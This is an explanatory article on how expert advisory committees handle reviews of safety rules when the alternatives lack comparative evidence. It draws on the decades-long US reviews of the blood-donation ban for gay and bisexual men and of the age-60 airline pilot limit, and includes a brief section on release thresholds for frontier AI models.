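# How expert advisory bodies revise rules when the alternatives cannot yet be tested

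## What is an advisory review, and what counts as a stall?

An advisory body is a group of experts that recommends what a rule should be but does not make the rule. A decision-maker, which may be an agency, a minister, a legislature or the leadership of a company, can adopt or ignore the advice. An advisory review is a recurring task in which an advisory body re-examines a safety rule already in force and recommends keeping or changing it.

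The existing rule stays in force unless the review recommends a change. Reviews of this kind often have to compare that rule, which has a track record, with alternatives that have none because nobody has lived under them. A committee can therefore think poorly of the existing rule and still have no data showing that any particular replacement would do better. Committees in that position have often advised keeping the rule, sometimes in successive reviews over decades.

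### How a review runs

American federal practice is a convenient model because the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 and agency guidance spell out most of the steps. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a guide written for Congress, reports 1,021 committees under the act in fiscal year 2023.

Congress, the President or an agency creates the committee. The head of the sponsoring agency normally picks the members, unless a statute or presidential directive gives that job to someone else. The law requires a fair balance of viewpoints among the members. The median committee had 16 members in 2020. A committee must file a charter defining its mission before it can meet.

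So the decision-maker usually chooses its own advisers. It also largely controls what they discuss. A government employee called the designated federal officer calls each meeting, approves the agenda and must attend. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and the blood supply, officials generally write the questions too. The agency's guidance, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), calls for questions with few qualifiers and no leading wording. A chair who wants a vote on another question should first check with FDA officials that it is appropriate and fits the announced topic.

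Members get background papers in advance, then hear presentations and usually public comments at the meeting. The Department of Health and Human Services gave each public speaker five minutes at a two-day session on blood donation, according to its official notice, *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Blood Safety and Availability* (2010).

Members of an advisory panel may not answer the question they are asked, even when it is carefully worded. On April 30, 2026, an FDA panel considered camizestrant, a breast cancer drug from AstraZeneca. FDA asked whether patients gained a clinically meaningful benefit from switching to the drug as soon as a test found a certain mutation, before scans showed the cancer growing. A former FDA cancer regulator who attended told McKenzie, in an interview for *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, that members kept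 returning to the lack of a proven survival benefit. FDA and the company had both explained at the outset that the trial lacked the statistical power to show one. The panel voted 6–3 against the drug.

FDA recommends that members discuss the question first and then vote simultaneously, with each member's name and vote entered in the public record. Simultaneous voting is meant to keep earlier votes from influencing later ones. Members can explain their votes afterwards. Some meetings, such as those on trial design, usually end without a vote.

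The decision-maker then decides, and does not have to follow the advice. If a presidential committee issues a public report, the President must tell Congress what he proposes to do about it or why he will do nothing. Stuessy and Marchsteiner found no similar duty for other committees.

FDA usually follows its advisers' votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) covers 298 votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, and the agency's action matched 262 of them, or 88%. FDA followed favourable votes on new drugs more often than unfavourable ones, approving 142 of the 147 drugs that won a favourable vote but turning down only 40 of the 60 that did not. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, which covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and includes medical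 products other than drugs, reports a higher rate of disagreement, 22%.

These figures mostly concern products that a company has already put through trials, while people who want to change a safety rule may not have trial results. Agreement between advisers and officials also doesn't prove influence, since both read much the same evidence and could reach the same view separately.

### Worse, no different, or never compared

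When a committee declines to recommend an alternative, it may have found evidence that the alternative is worse, evidence that it makes no difference, or no evidence comparing it with the current rule. People often report all three as "the evidence does not support a change", which causes confusion because the phrase is true in each case.

A little notation helps. Call the existing rule A and the alternative B, and let *d* be the number of injuries per year under B minus the number under A:

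*d* = injuries under B − injuries under A

A positive *d* means that B does more harm. Nobody knows *d* exactly, so a study gives a range of plausible values. If the range runs from +3 to +7, every value is positive, and the committee has evidence that B is worse. If it runs from −0.2 to +0.2, the committee has evidence that the choice hardly affects injuries, and it can decide on cost or convenience. But if it runs from −8 to +12, B might prevent eight injuries a year or cause twelve more, and the committee has learned almost nothing about which rule is safer. If nobody has studied B at all, the committee knows as little or less.

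Comparative evidence is data showing how the outcomes of the existing rule differ from those of a specific alternative. Evidence too sparse, indirect or new to show which of the two rules does better can be called immature. An estimated difference of between −8 and +12 is immature evidence, even though it compares the two rules, because either rule could be the better one.

Medical statisticians have long complained about this confusion. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about if it was real. They found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, although their results were compatible with a gap of up to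 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

The same mistake can delay the use of a good treatment for years. Altman and Bland pointed to 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five of the trials showed a statistically significant effect on their own, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors had meanwhile been slow to recognize the value of streptokinase.

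Researchers can still establish "no difference" if they have enough data. Burton explained in a blog post for Cochrane UK, part of a network that compiles reviews of medical trials, that when a large body of data shows no detectable effect, one may reasonably conclude that any effect is trivially small and that further studies are unnecessary. A committee with hardly any data cannot draw that conclusion.

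An outsider can seldom tell from a vote count alone what a panel found. In the summer of 2026 an FDA panel voted 9–3 against deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA panel rejects Duchenne therapy over efficacy concerns* that the panel concluded the evidence did not demonstrate effectiveness, and that panelists also said the data on arm function deserved more study. This is a weaker finding than that the therapy had been shown not to work, but a headline about rejection could describe either.

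Some advisory bodies have a separate label for this situation. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which advises American doctors on screening and other preventive care, gives a service an "I" when the evidence is insufficient to recommend for or against offering it routinely.

### Two honest noes

A committee can criticise a rule and still keep it in the same meeting. Suppose a lakeside town closes its beach for 72 hours after heavy rain because storm drains carry sewage into the water. An alternative rule would reopen the beach after 24 hours if a quick test found few bacteria. The town asks nine experts to advise it on two questions.

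All nine members vote that the 72-hour rule is not ideal. Somebody picked the number decades ago. The rule keeps people out of clean water after a light storm, and it may let them back in too early after a very bad one.

Seven of the nine members vote no on the question "Is there enough evidence to adopt alternative B?" Nobody has swum there between 24 and 72 hours after a storm since the rule took effect, so the town has no record of how many people who swim then fall ill.

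The two answers are consistent. In one, the experts compare the 72-hour rule with an ideal rule, and a rule can be less than ideal even if no known alternative is better. In the other, they judge whether B meets a standard of proof. The experts don't know which of the two rules is safer, and neither answer depends on knowing that. An American blood-safety committee gave much the same two answers in June 2010 about the lifetime ban on donation by gay and bisexual men.

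The town's data has a gap because the closure stops anyone from collecting the records that would show whether it is too long. Airline pilots who wanted to fly past the age of 60 ran into a similar Catch-22.

Suppose the town had instead asked, "Is there enough evidence that 72 hours is safer than B?" With the same empty records, the same experts would have to vote no again. If the town had agreed beforehand to switch to B unless they voted yes, the beach would now reopen after 24 hours. The same evidence leads to the opposite outcome because the burden of proof has moved to the old rule. The side with the burden of proof must show its case, and it loses if the evidence is unclear.

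Whoever writes the question can therefore partly determine the outcome before anyone votes, possibly without meaning to. In its notice for the 2010 blood meeting, the Department of Health and Human Services asked members whether the available information was "sufficient to support a policy change at this time" and what studies they would need before a change. It did not list a question about whether the information was sufficient to support the ban.

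Requiring those who want a change to provide the evidence for it is a respectable habit, but not a universal one. Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, though they doubted that missing evidence always justifies inaction where public health is at stake. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, even though substantive evidence of their benefits and safety was lacking, as Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. Missing evidence keeps a restriction in place only if the members treat it as a reason to keep the restriction.

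### What makes a review a stall

A review is a stall when it meets three conditions together:

- It does not show the existing rule to be better than the alternative.
- Comparative evidence is missing.
- The committee keeps the rule for that reason.

The condition about reasons is the hardest for outsiders to check. A member who cites only missing data may have voted to keep a rule because change would be expensive or the public might lose confidence. Transcripts and explanations of votes help. If they suggest that cost or politics was the real reason, the decision does not count as a stall, even if the evidence was also missing.

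A review stalls when the committee leaves a rule unchanged because it does not know whether an alternative would be better. A reasoned reaffirmation also leaves the rule unchanged, but the committee can say why the present advice is right. The USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Section 2. Topic Selection, Prioritization, and Updating* describes a class of "reaffirmed" topics, such as screening for high blood pressure. These are well-established, evidence-based standards of practice, and the panel has judged that only a very high level of evidence would justify a new grade. Only recommendations graded A (firmly in favour) or D (against) qualify.

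A stall is also different from a case where the decision-maker rejects advice to change. If the nine experts had recommended alternative B and the mayor had kept the beach closed for 72 hours anyway, the town would still have its old rule, but the review would not have stalled. The distinction matters to anyone who wants the rule changed, because better data might end a stall but may not sway a mayor who has already rejected a recommendation to change it.

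A stall is not necessarily a mistake, since keeping an unproven rule can be sensible when an error would be deadly and the rule imposes little burden. A single stall may also be only a pause while somebody runs a study. A stall is more troubling when the next committee meets years later, finds the same gap in the evidence and gives the same answer.

### Release thresholds for AI models

Rules of this sort now exist for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A release threshold is a stated level of capability, risk or computing power at which a model needs extra review or safeguards, or may not be released. A computing-power threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Developers can measure that number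 early, but it is a crude measure of danger, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommended it only as a first filter. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting serious software flaws on its own. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as American aviation rules do when they allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds the most principled, but they found estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide releases and advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, wrote that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, and that the evidence on biological risk was too thin to support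 any numerical minimum. Experts who review such a threshold could easily be in the same position as the lakeside committee, unable to call the current threshold ideal or show that a different one would be safer.

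## Why did repeated US reviews keep the lifetime ban on blood donation by gay and bisexual men?

In September 1985 the FDA advised American blood banks to permanently reject any man who had had sex with another man, even once, since 1977. The ban lasted 30 years. Federal advisers or officials reviewed it in 2000, 2006, 2010 and 2013 and left it in place each time, although by 2010 the advisers were calling it a poor rule. It stayed mainly because nobody could show how much infected blood a looser rule would let into the supply.

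A deferral is a period, possibly lifelong, during which a person may not give blood. The lifetime deferral was easy to defend at first. AIDS had appeared in the United States mainly among gay men, and thousands of patients caught HIV, the virus that causes it, from transfusions or from clotting medicines made from donated plasma. Until a test became available in 1985, blood centres could do little except ask people at high risk not to donate. FDA's *Revised Recommendations for Reducing the Risk of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* (2015) estimates that testing and donor screening together cut the risk of transmission from about 1 in 2,500 units of blood to about 1 in 1.47 million transfusions. With so few infections left, it became very hard to estimate how many the ban was still preventing.

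### The 7–6 vote of 2000

On September 14, 2000, FDA asked its Blood Products Advisory Committee about a five-year deferral, which would admit men who had not had sex with another man for five years. The panel voted 7–6 that it lacked evidence that the change was safe. Andrew Dayton, an FDA medical officer, had estimated that about 62,300 more men would come forward to donate and that 1.7 more HIV-infected units might go undetected, according to *Gay Men Still Can't Give Blood*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News. Tests were already missing about 10 infected units a year out of 12 million, and those units infected two or three people.

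John Boyle, a blood-safety consultant to the FDA, said he didn't think there was enough information to make a decision, according to NNBW's *Scientific advisers reject easing of ban on gay male blood donors*, a longer version of the same report. Taken literally, that is a reason to make no decision, which left the ban in place.

The American Red Cross had a different objection. Its chief medical officer, Rebecca Haley, said blood banks could not make a change that would increase the number of infectious donations. On that view, Dayton's estimate of 1.7 units was reason enough to reject the change, and more research would help only if it lowered the estimate to zero. Half the country's blood banks disagreed and wanted to shorten the ban to one year, which went further than FDA had proposed.

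FDA held a public workshop in March 2006 but said at the start that it would make no decision there. Jay Epstein, FDA's head of blood research, used the meeting to explain how donor exclusions remain in place after tests become available. When a new infection threatens the blood supply, FDA first excludes groups at risk, and a test and then better tests follow. FDA usually keeps the exclusions anyway as an overlapping safeguard, he said, "especially when data are lacking" on how much safety each layer adds (transcript of FDA's *Behavior-Based Donor Deferrals in the NAT Era*, 2006). He added that such data are seldom available. He also acknowledged the critics' point that one could instead take the test as given and ask what the exclusion adds to it.

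By then the Red Cross had changed its mind. From 2006 it joined the two other main blood-banking organisations in supporting a one-year deferral.

### How infected blood gets past a good test

A newly infected person can pass on HIV during the "window period", before any test detects it. Older tests detected antibodies, which can take weeks to appear. Nucleic acid testing (NAT), which American blood banks began using in 1999, detects the virus's genetic material and shortens the window to roughly 9 to 11 days. If a man caught HIV when he last had sex, NAT will detect it whether that was one year ago or five. Blood banks that wanted a one-year rule argued in 2000 that waiting longer than a year therefore added nothing.

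The remaining worry was human error. Blood centres quarantine each unit until its test results are in, but staff occasionally release a unit by mistake. If more infected men gave blood, more infected units would be in quarantine, and staff might accidentally release a few more even though the test had detected the infection. The Department of Health and Human Services explained this in its notice for the 2010 meeting, and added that computerized inventory controls would probably reduce such errors.

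A deferral of any length also depends on donors reporting what they have done. In surveys, between 0.2% and 2% of donors admitted leaving out something that should have excluded them. At least 7% of British men who had had sex with men said they had given blood afterwards, despite Britain's lifetime ban at the time. If a man is willing to conceal sex last month, it makes little difference whether the deferral lasts one year or a lifetime. But under a shorter deferral, some new donors might misremember a date, and some men who had ignored a ban they thought unfair might comply.

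Estimates of the added risk had fallen about tenfold by 2009, when modellers used nationwide reports of release errors instead of old records from New York State. They expected a five-year deferral to let through an extra 0.03 HIV-infected units in its first year and a one-year deferral an extra 0.18, compared with a baseline of about six. If every year were like the first, the one-year rule would let through one more infected unit every five or six years. The uncertainty range for both rules was zero to one unit. The modellers warned that they needed better figures for several inputs, including how many men who had abstained for one or five years carried HIV.

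So by 2010 there was a fairly reassuring estimate of the added risk, and no American experience to check it against.

### June 2010

The Advisory Committee on Blood Safety and Availability, which advises the health department, considered the ban on June 10 and 11, 2010. Officials offered five options: no change, a deferral of ten years, five years or one year, or replacing the special rule for gay men with questions about sexual behaviour for all donors. Metro Weekly's *Mixed Messages on Blood* (2010) quotes the formal question as "Should the current indefinite deferral . . . be changed at the present time?" The committee voted no, nine to six.

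Members seem to have understood the question differently because it did not specify what would replace the ban. After more discussion, they voted 14–0 that the ban was "suboptimal" because it allowed some high-risk donations while preventing some low-risk ones, and they asked for research. FDA later quoted the committee as recommending that the policy, "while suboptimal, should be retained pending the completion of targeted research studies". The Washington Times (2010) reported that the members said current research could not support a change to a specific alternative.

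The discussion helps to explain why a committee that unanimously disliked the ban kept it. Very few members were impressed by a one-year deferral, although the main blood-banking organisations supported it and the modelled increase in risk was small. Several thought that any fixed number of years was arbitrary. They would have preferred to screen each donor for risky behaviour, but this was the option they knew least about, because nobody had validated a questionnaire for it. Harvey Klein, a transfusion specialist at the National Institutes of Health and a non-voting member, told them that anyone could think of a better way to word a question, but that nobody could be certain it was better without testing it.

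Patients who depend on blood products had argued for keeping the ban. Many people with hemophilia caught HIV from clotting medicines in the 1980s, and their organisations did not want to be the ones to discover that a new rule was a mistake. The National Hemophilia Foundation's medical advisers noted in its *Resolution on Blood Donor Deferral Policy*, adopted the day before the meeting, that 53% of new HIV infections were in men who had sex with men and that infections were rising in this group. They also feared unforeseen infections, and concluded that "the precautionary principle dictates that no change be made". Mark Skinner, speaking for a coalition of plasma users, said, "We don't know what the next HIV will be," and that deferral rules were not judgments about individual donors.

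Better HIV data could address only part of the case for the ban. A study of HIV in donors, however large, could not rule out the danger of an unknown virus that might spread first among gay men, as HIV did. Anyone who gave full weight to this fear would have had reason to keep the ban indefinitely.

The ACLU (2010), an American civil liberties organisation, objected that the ban excluded all gay and bisexual men whatever their individual sexual history. A speaker for Gay Men's Health Crisis, an AIDS organisation in New York, called it a "very blunt instrument". The critics' best evidence was that FDA made people wait one year after sex with a sex worker or a partner known to have HIV, but banned a man for life if he had had sex with another man once, in 1978.

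### The research that followed

The health department set up a working group from several agencies and published a research plan in July 2011. It expected to finish the first three studies in 18 to 24 months, according to the National Hemophilia Foundation's *HHS Releases Next Steps on MSM Blood Donation Issue* (2011). A fourth study, expected to take 24 to 36 months, would examine whether extra testing before or after donation could keep blood safe while researchers collected data on men whom the ban excluded.

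The proposed trial would have had a small group try an alternative so that researchers could collect data. In March 2012 the department asked the public how to design such a trial, but after reading the replies the working group gave up the idea because of the statistical, financial and logistical difficulties. The statistical difficulty was that HIV is transmitted in only about one in 1.47 million transfusions, so a trial with 10,000 donors would almost certainly record no infections under either rule.

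The remaining work was complete by mid-2014. The review of release errors found that they posed minimal HIV risk because inventories had been computerized. This finding removed much of the fear behind the earlier models. Researchers who interviewed potential donors found that people did not answer the questionnaire literally. When asked about a specific act, they tended to answer whether their blood was safe.

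A much larger study covered just over half of the national blood supply and compared donors who tested positive for HIV and other viruses with donors who did not. A history of sex between men was associated with a 62-fold increase in the odds of HIV, compared with a 2.3-fold increase for having had several partners of the opposite sex in the past year. Defenders of some special rule for gay men could cite these figures, as FDA did.

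The last study weakened the case for the lifetime ban. From surveys, researchers estimated that 2.6% of male donors had had sex with men. Earlier estimates were 0.6% in 1993 and 1.2% in 1998, so more men appeared to be ignoring the rule, although the methods differed. Only 0.25% of these donors had HIV, compared with 11–12% of men who regularly had sex with men, so they had apparently judged their own risk rather well. About half of the men breaking the ban said they would obey a one-year rule.

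These were good studies of how the existing rule was working. None of them compared it with a one-year deferral, because no American blood bank was using one.

In December 2013 the same committee added a condition for changing the ban. It asked the government to fund a national system to monitor infections in donated blood, and wanted the system in place "prior to the implementation of any change", as The Washington Times (2013) reported. Some members tried to start a discussion of how the ban might change, but others persuaded them to wait for the final research results in 2014.

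A monitoring system couldn't show beforehand which rule was safer, but it could reveal a mistake before many patients were hurt. It was sensible for the committee to want one, since the trial that might have settled the question was impossible. The condition also meant that ending the ban now depended on funding as well as on scientific evidence.

### The evidence from Australia

The best comparison of the two rules came from an Australian study, which a medical journal accepted on June 4, 2010, a week before the committee met and voted. Australian states had switched to a 12-month deferral at different times between 1996 and 2000, so Seed, Kiely and colleagues, in *No evidence of a significantly increased risk of transfusion-transmitted human immunodeficiency virus*, counted HIV-positive donations in each state for the five years before its switch and the five years after.

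They found 24 among 4,025,571 donations before and 24 among 4,964,628 after, or about 6.0 and 4.8 per million. The later rate was 19% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from a 54% fall to a 43% rise.

That range includes both benefit and harm, so the evidence looks immature by the standard of the lakeside example, but the numbers involved were very small. A 43% rise would have meant fewer than three extra HIV-positive donations per million, and these were donations that testing had caught. When the blood service traced earlier donations from the repeat donors who tested positive, it found no infected recipients. The study could not show that the new rule was exactly as safe as the old ones, but it suggested that a large increase in risk was very unlikely.

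The interviews with infected donors were less comfortable. Before the change, 2 of the 15 who disclosed any risk factor had, or probably had, a history of sex with men. Afterwards it was 5 of 16. Numbers this small could easily differ by chance, and Seed and colleagues said so, but they could not rule out that the new rule had attracted infected donors. All five men had had sex with a man in the 12 months before donating, so the new rule would have excluded them if they had answered accurately. Seed and colleagues concluded that honesty on the questionnaire mattered more than the length of the deferral. (Not every forecast took this on board. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, has on file a 2012 model of donor risk that assumed perfect compliance.)

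The study had other weaknesses. Australia introduced NAT in June 2000, during the study period in most states, and added other safety measures over the same decade. Infected people were also learning of their infections earlier and may have stopped trying to donate. Before the change, Victoria and the Northern Territory had a five-year deferral rather than a lifetime ban. Seed and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to countries with different epidemics.

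FDA was less cautious when it used the study in 2015. It called the Australian data "particularly compelling" and said Australia had changed from a lifetime or indefinite deferral. It also reported no change in the proportion of HIV-positive donors with sex between men as a risk factor, though that proportion had more than doubled in the small sample. FDA did mention the important difference that Australian donors, unlike American donors, sign a declaration in front of staff and can face fines or prison for false answers.

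### Two panels in late 2014

On November 13, 2014, the health department's committee voted 16–2 for a one-year deferral, together with a monitoring system and a plan for explaining the change to the public. The Washington Times (2014) reported that Richard Benjamin of the Red Cross presented the Australian results. The members also had a specific recommendation, which their predecessors in 2010 had lacked. The working group had considered six options and chosen the one-year deferral, so the committee could vote on that instead of on change in general.

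The FDA's Blood Products Advisory Committee met less than three weeks later, on December 2, and the mood was quite different. Susan Leitman, a panelist, said that the science made her "very wary" of a one-year rule. She thought the discussion had turned from transfusion safety to policy and civil rights, according to The Washington Times (2014). Corey Dubin, the head of an organisation of blood users, said that any assurance about safety would "evaporate" without a fully funded monitoring system. An FDA official could say only that funding was under discussion. The panel did not vote.

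FDA called the second meeting to discuss ways of measuring new HIV infections in donors. Some members spoke in favour of a one-year deferral, but most wanted monitoring first, as the other committee had in 2013. Campaigners took the meeting as a rejection, and Mother Jones wrote that even this modest step was too much for FDA's experts, which overstated the panel's opposition. The two panels had much the same science, but the other committee was judging a package that included monitoring, while FDA's panel was considering a monitoring system that was not yet funded.

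FDA described more agreement among the advisory committees in 2023 than it had in 2015. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023), it wrote that the committees had agreed that the evidence supported a 12-month deferral. Its 2015 account mentions a vote by the health department's committee and support from "some" members of FDA's own committee.

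The FDA announced that same month that it intended to change the rule, and it issued the final guidance in December 2015. The guidance allowed men to give blood if they had not had sex with another man for a year.

### Why one year?

FDA accepted that the window period was about nine days, so the biology of HIV did not explain a one-year wait. It argued for a wait longer than the window period because people misremember dates and misreport what they do. It chose one year because Australia had tried that and FDA had no robust data on anything shorter. It rejected dropping all HIV-related deferrals and relying on tests alone, which it estimated might increase HIV infections from transfusion about fourfold. It also rejected individual risk assessment because nobody had validated a questionnaire, the same gap that had troubled the committee in 2010.

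The American studies also influenced the decision. They showed that donors increasingly ignored the lifetime ban, so keeping it no longer looked like the safe choice. When the advisers compared the ban with an uncertain alternative in 2000, they assumed the ban would keep working, but by 2014 they knew it was working less well each decade.

Political pressure is harder to weigh. EDGE Media Network's *U.S. Panel Partially Lifts Ban on Gay Men Donating Blood* reported that 82 members of Congress had signed a letter in August 2013 saying that the policy turned away healthy donors and encouraged discrimination. Such letters may well have kept the research going, but they did not determine the result, since many of the ban's opponents also disliked the one-year rule. In a December 15 letter posted on a U.S. Senate (2014) site, lawmakers told the health secretary of their "deep concerns" about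 it. The Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights organisation, said that the proposal still stigmatized gay and bisexual men, according to Peters (2014), in *Committee Recommendation on Change to Blood Donation Ban*. A gay man in a faithful marriage still could not give blood unless he and his husband abstained from sex for a year. FDA adopted the one-year rule anyway, and blood shortages hardly figured in its reasons.

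### Canada's test, and Britain's shorter route

Canada also had an indefinite ban, but it stated more plainly than the United States what standard an alternative would have to meet. A risk assessment published by Canadian Blood Services, which runs the blood supply in most of the country, proposed that any change must bring "an improved or equivalent level of safety by comparison to what now exists".

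This test puts the burden of proof on the people who want change and, read strictly, is almost impossible to meet. One Canadian model from 2003 predicted that a one-year deferral would let through one additional infected unit every 16 years. Updated laboratory error rates later reduced that estimate tenfold, but it was still above zero. A committee could therefore approve the change if it took "equivalent" to mean "no difference anyone could detect", but not if it took the word to mean "no additional risk whatever". The test also leaves out the benefit of having more donors, which matters to patients when blood runs short.

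Canada got past its own test by shortening the deferral in steps. In July 2013 it adopted a five-year deferral on the understanding that it would review the results after two years. Monitoring found no rise in HIV rates among donors and no harm to compliance or public trust, so Canadian Blood Services asked for permission to shorten the deferral to one year, as it explained in its *Report on donor selection criteria*. The United States skipped the five-year stage. FDA's working group had found no compelling data that five years would be safer than one, although some had argued that the longer deferral would give time to react to a new disease.

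In mid-2010, Britain, Canada and the United States all had essentially the same lifetime ban, so an American committee could not have learned much from the other two countries. FDA's 2015 guidance lists Britain among the countries that had changed to a one-year deferral. Britain and Canada then both adopted three-month deferrals before the United States did, giving FDA the kind of evidence that Australia had provided earlier.

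### Three months, in a pandemic

FDA began to collect arguments for the next change almost at once. In July 2016, it invited comments "supported by scientific evidence" on its new rules (*Blood Donor Deferral Policy for Reducing the Risk of Human Immunodeficiency Virus*, 2016). It now had the monitoring system that the advisers had demanded, the Transfusion Transmissible Infections Monitoring System (TTIMS), so for the first time it could compare two rules using data from American donors.

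Grebe, Busch and colleagues (2020) estimated the chance of HIV infection from red blood cells given by first-time donors at 0.32 per million transfusions before the one-year rule (uncertainty range 0.29 to 0.65) and 0.35 per million after it (0.31 to 0.65). This is much better evidence than anyone had in 2010, but it is about the 2015 change and has little direct bearing on a three-month rule.

To support a three-month deferral, FDA relied on evidence from Britain and Canada, which had reported no safety problems after making the same change, and on NAT, which detects HIV well within three months of infection. It issued the rule in April 2020 for immediate use, because of COVID-19 and reported blood shortages. Most of the scientific case did not depend on the pandemic, but the shortage probably explains why the change came that month and took effect at once. A tightening blood supply had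 also been one of FDA's reasons for reviewing the ban in 2000, when its advisers voted against changing it. A shortage seems to have helped only when there was also experience from other countries to support the change.

At the same time, FDA relaxed its rules for people who had exchanged sex for money or drugs or had injected drugs. In 2015 it had kept their lifetime deferrals, saying there were few data on the HIV risk of people who had stopped. In 2020 it cut both deferrals to three months, citing British and Canadian experience and the tests used to screen blood. FDA had not first tried a one-year deferral for either group, as it had for gay men. By then it was evidently more willing to act on other countries' experience.

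### The same questions for everyone

In May 2023 FDA dropped the separate rule for gay and bisexual men. Blood banks now ask every donor whether they have had a new sexual partner, or more than one partner, in the past three months. If the answer to either is yes, they also ask about anal sex, which carries a much higher risk of HIV than other kinds of sex, and anyone who has had it in that period must wait to donate. A man with one long-term male partner can therefore give blood without abstaining, while some heterosexual donors who were previously eligible must now wait. The new rule is close to what the committee members had wanted in 2010.

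FDA had meanwhile paid for a study of the question that stopped them, which was whether asking donors about their own behaviour could replace a waiting period for all men who have sex with men. The study, ADVANCE (Assessing Donor Variability And New Concepts in Eligibility), recruited men from this group and measured how HIV infection related to particular behaviours, such as anal sex, and how many of the men took drugs to prevent HIV. Unlike the Australian study, it was not a before-and-after comparison, so it couldn't show what would happen to the blood supply once the new questions were in use.

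In its 2023 guidance, FDA described what ADVANCE had examined but gave none of the infection rates. It relied much more on Britain and Canada, which had adopted the same kind of questions in 2021 and 2022, based on their own surveillance and risk assessments, and had reported no safety concerns. That was at most about two years of experience, and a lack of reported concerns is weaker evidence than a count of infections. A systematic review summarized by America's Blood Centers, an association of blood banks, found several gaps in the observational studies on gay and bisexual donors. An individual questionnaire depends on details such as anal sex, condom use and the time since a donor's last sexual contact with a man, but none of the studies of what happened after countries relaxed their rules reported them.

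One of FDA's objections from 2015 also remained partly unanswered. The agency had said that donors' reports of monogamy were unreliable, because about a quarter of supposedly monogamous couples, gay or straight, were not monogamous. The 2023 questions do not solve this, since donors can't report a partner's affair that they don't know about. By 2023, however, two countries with similar epidemics were using such questions without apparent trouble, and American monitoring had found no rise in risk after the earlier relaxation. FDA said it would keep using TTIMS to watch for problems.

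The new rule still keeps out some gay and bisexual men, now because they take drugs to prevent HIV. These drugs can delay when a blood test detects an infection, so anyone who takes them must wait three months after the last pill or two years after the last injection before donating.

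## Why did the age limit of 60 for airline pilots survive decades of review?

From March 1960 to December 2007, American airline pilots had to stop flying airliners when they turned 60. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, reconsidered the limit in every decade up to the 1990s and kept it each time, even after a government panel found nothing medically special about the age of 60. Blood researchers could at least study men who donated despite the ban, but airline pilots could not evade the age limit, so the major American airlines had no pilots over 60 and no record of how well such pilots flew.

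### The reasons given in 1959

The FAA gave medical reasons when it adopted the rule in December 1959, and it restated them in the Federal Register (1995). Body and mind deteriorate with age. Sudden incapacity, mainly from heart attacks and strokes, becomes more frequent in any group of people reaching 60, and no test could predict which of them would suffer it. The FAA also worried about fatigue and slower judgment in an emergency, which are harder to measure. These risks were more serious because the oldest pilots had seniority and tended to fly the largest aircraft with the most passengers.

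The argument for an age limit depends on both the rise in risk with age and the lack of a test to identify which pilots are becoming dangerous. If doctors could identify them, the FAA could ground only those pilots. But the argument does not justify choosing 60 rather than 58 or 63, and the FAA admitted in 1959 that scientists could not yet determine a retirement age.

In *The Age 60 Rule*, Wilkening (2002), a physician who calls the rule age discrimination, traces the age limit to American Airlines. The airline required its pilots to retire at 60. In 1958 it lost an arbitration over three captains who wanted to keep flying, and a pilots' strike then forced it to reinstate them. In February 1959 its chief executive, C. R. Smith, wrote to Elwood Quesada, the head of the FAA, that the agency might have to set a suitable retirement age. Smith also sent figures showing that younger pilots needed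 less training to switch to jets. The FAA's lawyers thought the figures were too weak and recommended using medical data instead. Quesada joined American's board soon after he left the FAA.

The FAA replied in 1995 that it had followed its normal procedures and had not acted for any airline. The letters, some of which came out through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, make Smith's influence hard to dismiss. But the rule could still be a good one despite its origin, which doesn't settle whether pilots of 61 are safe.

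The rule's legal form probably mattered more to its survival. The FAA wrote it as an operating rule for airlines rather than a medical standard for pilots. As Wilkening explains, a pilot who was refused a medical certificate could appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), where the FAA had the burden of proof. A pilot who objected to an operating rule had to go to a federal appeals court and bear that burden, and the court would accept the FAA's factual findings if substantial evidence supported them.

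### From the unfinished study to the abandoned trial

Testing each pilot was the obvious alternative to the age limit. In the early 1960s the FAA began studying whether tests could show which pilots over 60 were still fit to fly, but it never finished the study, according to *Professional Pilots Federation v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1997), a D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling that recounts the early reviews. In 1970 the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked the FAA to replace the limit with individual medical and performance tests. The FAA refused, saying that more frequent examinations would not prevent incapacitation, because doctors did not yet have good enough warning signs to look for.

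The union had filed seven major lawsuits against the limit, but later in the decade it became one of the rule's firmest supporters. Wilkening attributes this change to the union's growing number of younger members, who moved up to better-paid seats sooner when captains had to leave at 60. She opposes the rule, but the incentive she describes is clear.

In 1979 Congress told the National Institutes of Health to conduct an independent study of the age limit, and a panel of the National Institute on Aging reported in August 1981. The panel found "no special medical significance" in 60 as a retirement age. It nevertheless advised keeping the limit for captains and first officers (co-pilots) and extending it to small commuter airlines, because no medical or performance test could identify the pilots who would become a hazard.

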